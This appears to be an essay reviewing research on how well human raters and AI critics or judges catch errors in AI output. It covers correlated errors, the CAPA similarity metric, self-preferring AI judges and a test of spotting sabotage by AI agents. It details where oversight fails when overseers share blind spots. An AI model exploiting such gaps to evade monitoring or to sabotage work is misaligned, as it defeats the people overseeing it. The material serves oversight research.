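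A critic is most useful when it catches errors that the rater would miss. Suppose a rater and a critic each miss 40 of 100 errors, and the rater accepts every valid criticism. About 16 errors will go undetected if their misses are independent, compared with 40 if they both miss the same errors.

The results from Xu, Dahmani and colleagues suggest that people and GPT-5 mini make errors on many of the same questions. The model was wrong on about 31% of the questions, and on 8.9% of all questions it was wrong while people were right. People were thus right on only about 29% of the questions that the model got wrong, compared with 50% of all questions. This difference corresponds to a negative covariance in the catch-rate formula.

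*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures the overlap between models by extending error consistency, the statistic that Geirhos and colleagues had used to compare people with image classifiers. The extended version, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), distinguishes between different wrong answers and accounts for the probability a model gives each option. It has the same formula as error consistency but defines observed agreement (c_obs) and the agreement expected by chance (c_exp) differently.

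For multiple-choice questions, c_obs is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each picked an option according to its own probabilities, averaged over the questions. The agreement expected from unrelated models is

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × mean of 1/(n − 1)

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer, and n is the number of options in a question. The last part reflects the chance that two models that are both wrong will choose the same wrong option.

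Suppose two models each answer 100 four-option questions with complete certainty. Each gets 80 right, and 12 of the questions they get wrong are the same. Ordinary error consistency is 0.50 regardless of which wrong answers they give. CAPA is 0.54 if they choose the same wrong option on all 12 shared questions and 0.19 if they never do.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose errors were more like their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. The correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the models being judged. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. The Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% vs. 41%).

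The judges may have favoured similar models only because they made the same mistakes. A judge that relies on its own answer will approve a mistake it shares, as a human rater would. However, the study is correlational, and its models are now well over a year old.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different developers. If this trend has continued, adding a second AI judge may protect against errors less than it seems to.

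A critic can help raters even if it makes the same errors as the model it reviews. In the OpenAI trial, the same model wrote summaries and criticised them, and people still found more flaws with its help. Recognising a mistake can be easier than avoiding it. But that critic had learned from the same pool of people it later assisted, so it may also have learned to overlook what they overlooked. The most useful critic for human-like errors would fail on different cases from both the rater and the model under review. None of these trials chose a critic in this way.

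### Answering first, pooling raters and allowing more time

A simpler remedy that doesn't need another model is to have raters answer a question before they see the model's answer, so that it can't influence their first answer. Jain and colleagues cite 2021 work by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that requiring an initial decision can reduce overreliance.

Answering before seeing the AI's output can protect a rater only against mistakes she wouldn't make herself. In the reasoning experiment by Shaw and Nave, many people would have given the tempting wrong answer even without the assistant. Participants in the adviser experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues answered first but still accepted most of the human-like errors and few of the non-human ones. Answering first should therefore help mainly with non-human errors. Dong and colleagues also had their experts answer first, but had no comparison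 group that saw the AI's scores from the start.

Asking people to reflect can make them less accurate. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people checked AI-written plans and drafts for errors. Their estimated accuracy was highest with a "what if" prompt, lower with no prompt, and lowest with a prompt about assumptions.

Pooling several raters' judgments reduces the effect of individual mistakes. In the first round of the fact-checking trial by Jain and colleagues, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and the majority vote 80.6%, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. A majority vote of five raters with that accuracy and unrelated errors would have been right about 90% of the time. The shortfall suggests that raters often misjudged the same sentences, and pooling can't remove errors that most raters share.

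Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found a similar overall gain, from 43.5% accuracy for individuals to 49.9% for the majority vote. On a test of spotting sabotage by AI agents, however, the majority vote did slightly worse than individuals (42.2% vs. 43.8%). The difference is about one question in 64, but voting does tend to lower accuracy when most people make the same mistake. Pooling should therefore work well for non-human errors that only a few raters miss, but poorly for misconceptions that most raters share.

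Pooling may also lose some of its value if all the raters use the same aid. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small test in which four people rated a research paper with the help of the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The test is too small to prove much, but agreement among raters who read the same critique is weaker evidence than agreement among raters who worked separately.

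More time should help when a rater would recognise an error but hasn't reached it yet, such as an invented quotation from a long article or an odd file name in a large project. It should help less with a fallacy the rater would accept even on a second reading. Saunders and colleagues set no time limit, yet unaided reviewers found only 27% of the hidden flaws. On the short problems used by Shaw and Nave, a 30-second limit made little difference to how often people adopted wrong answers. Measuring the effect of time on long outputs would require giving some raters longer than others to check the same work, and none of these trials did that.
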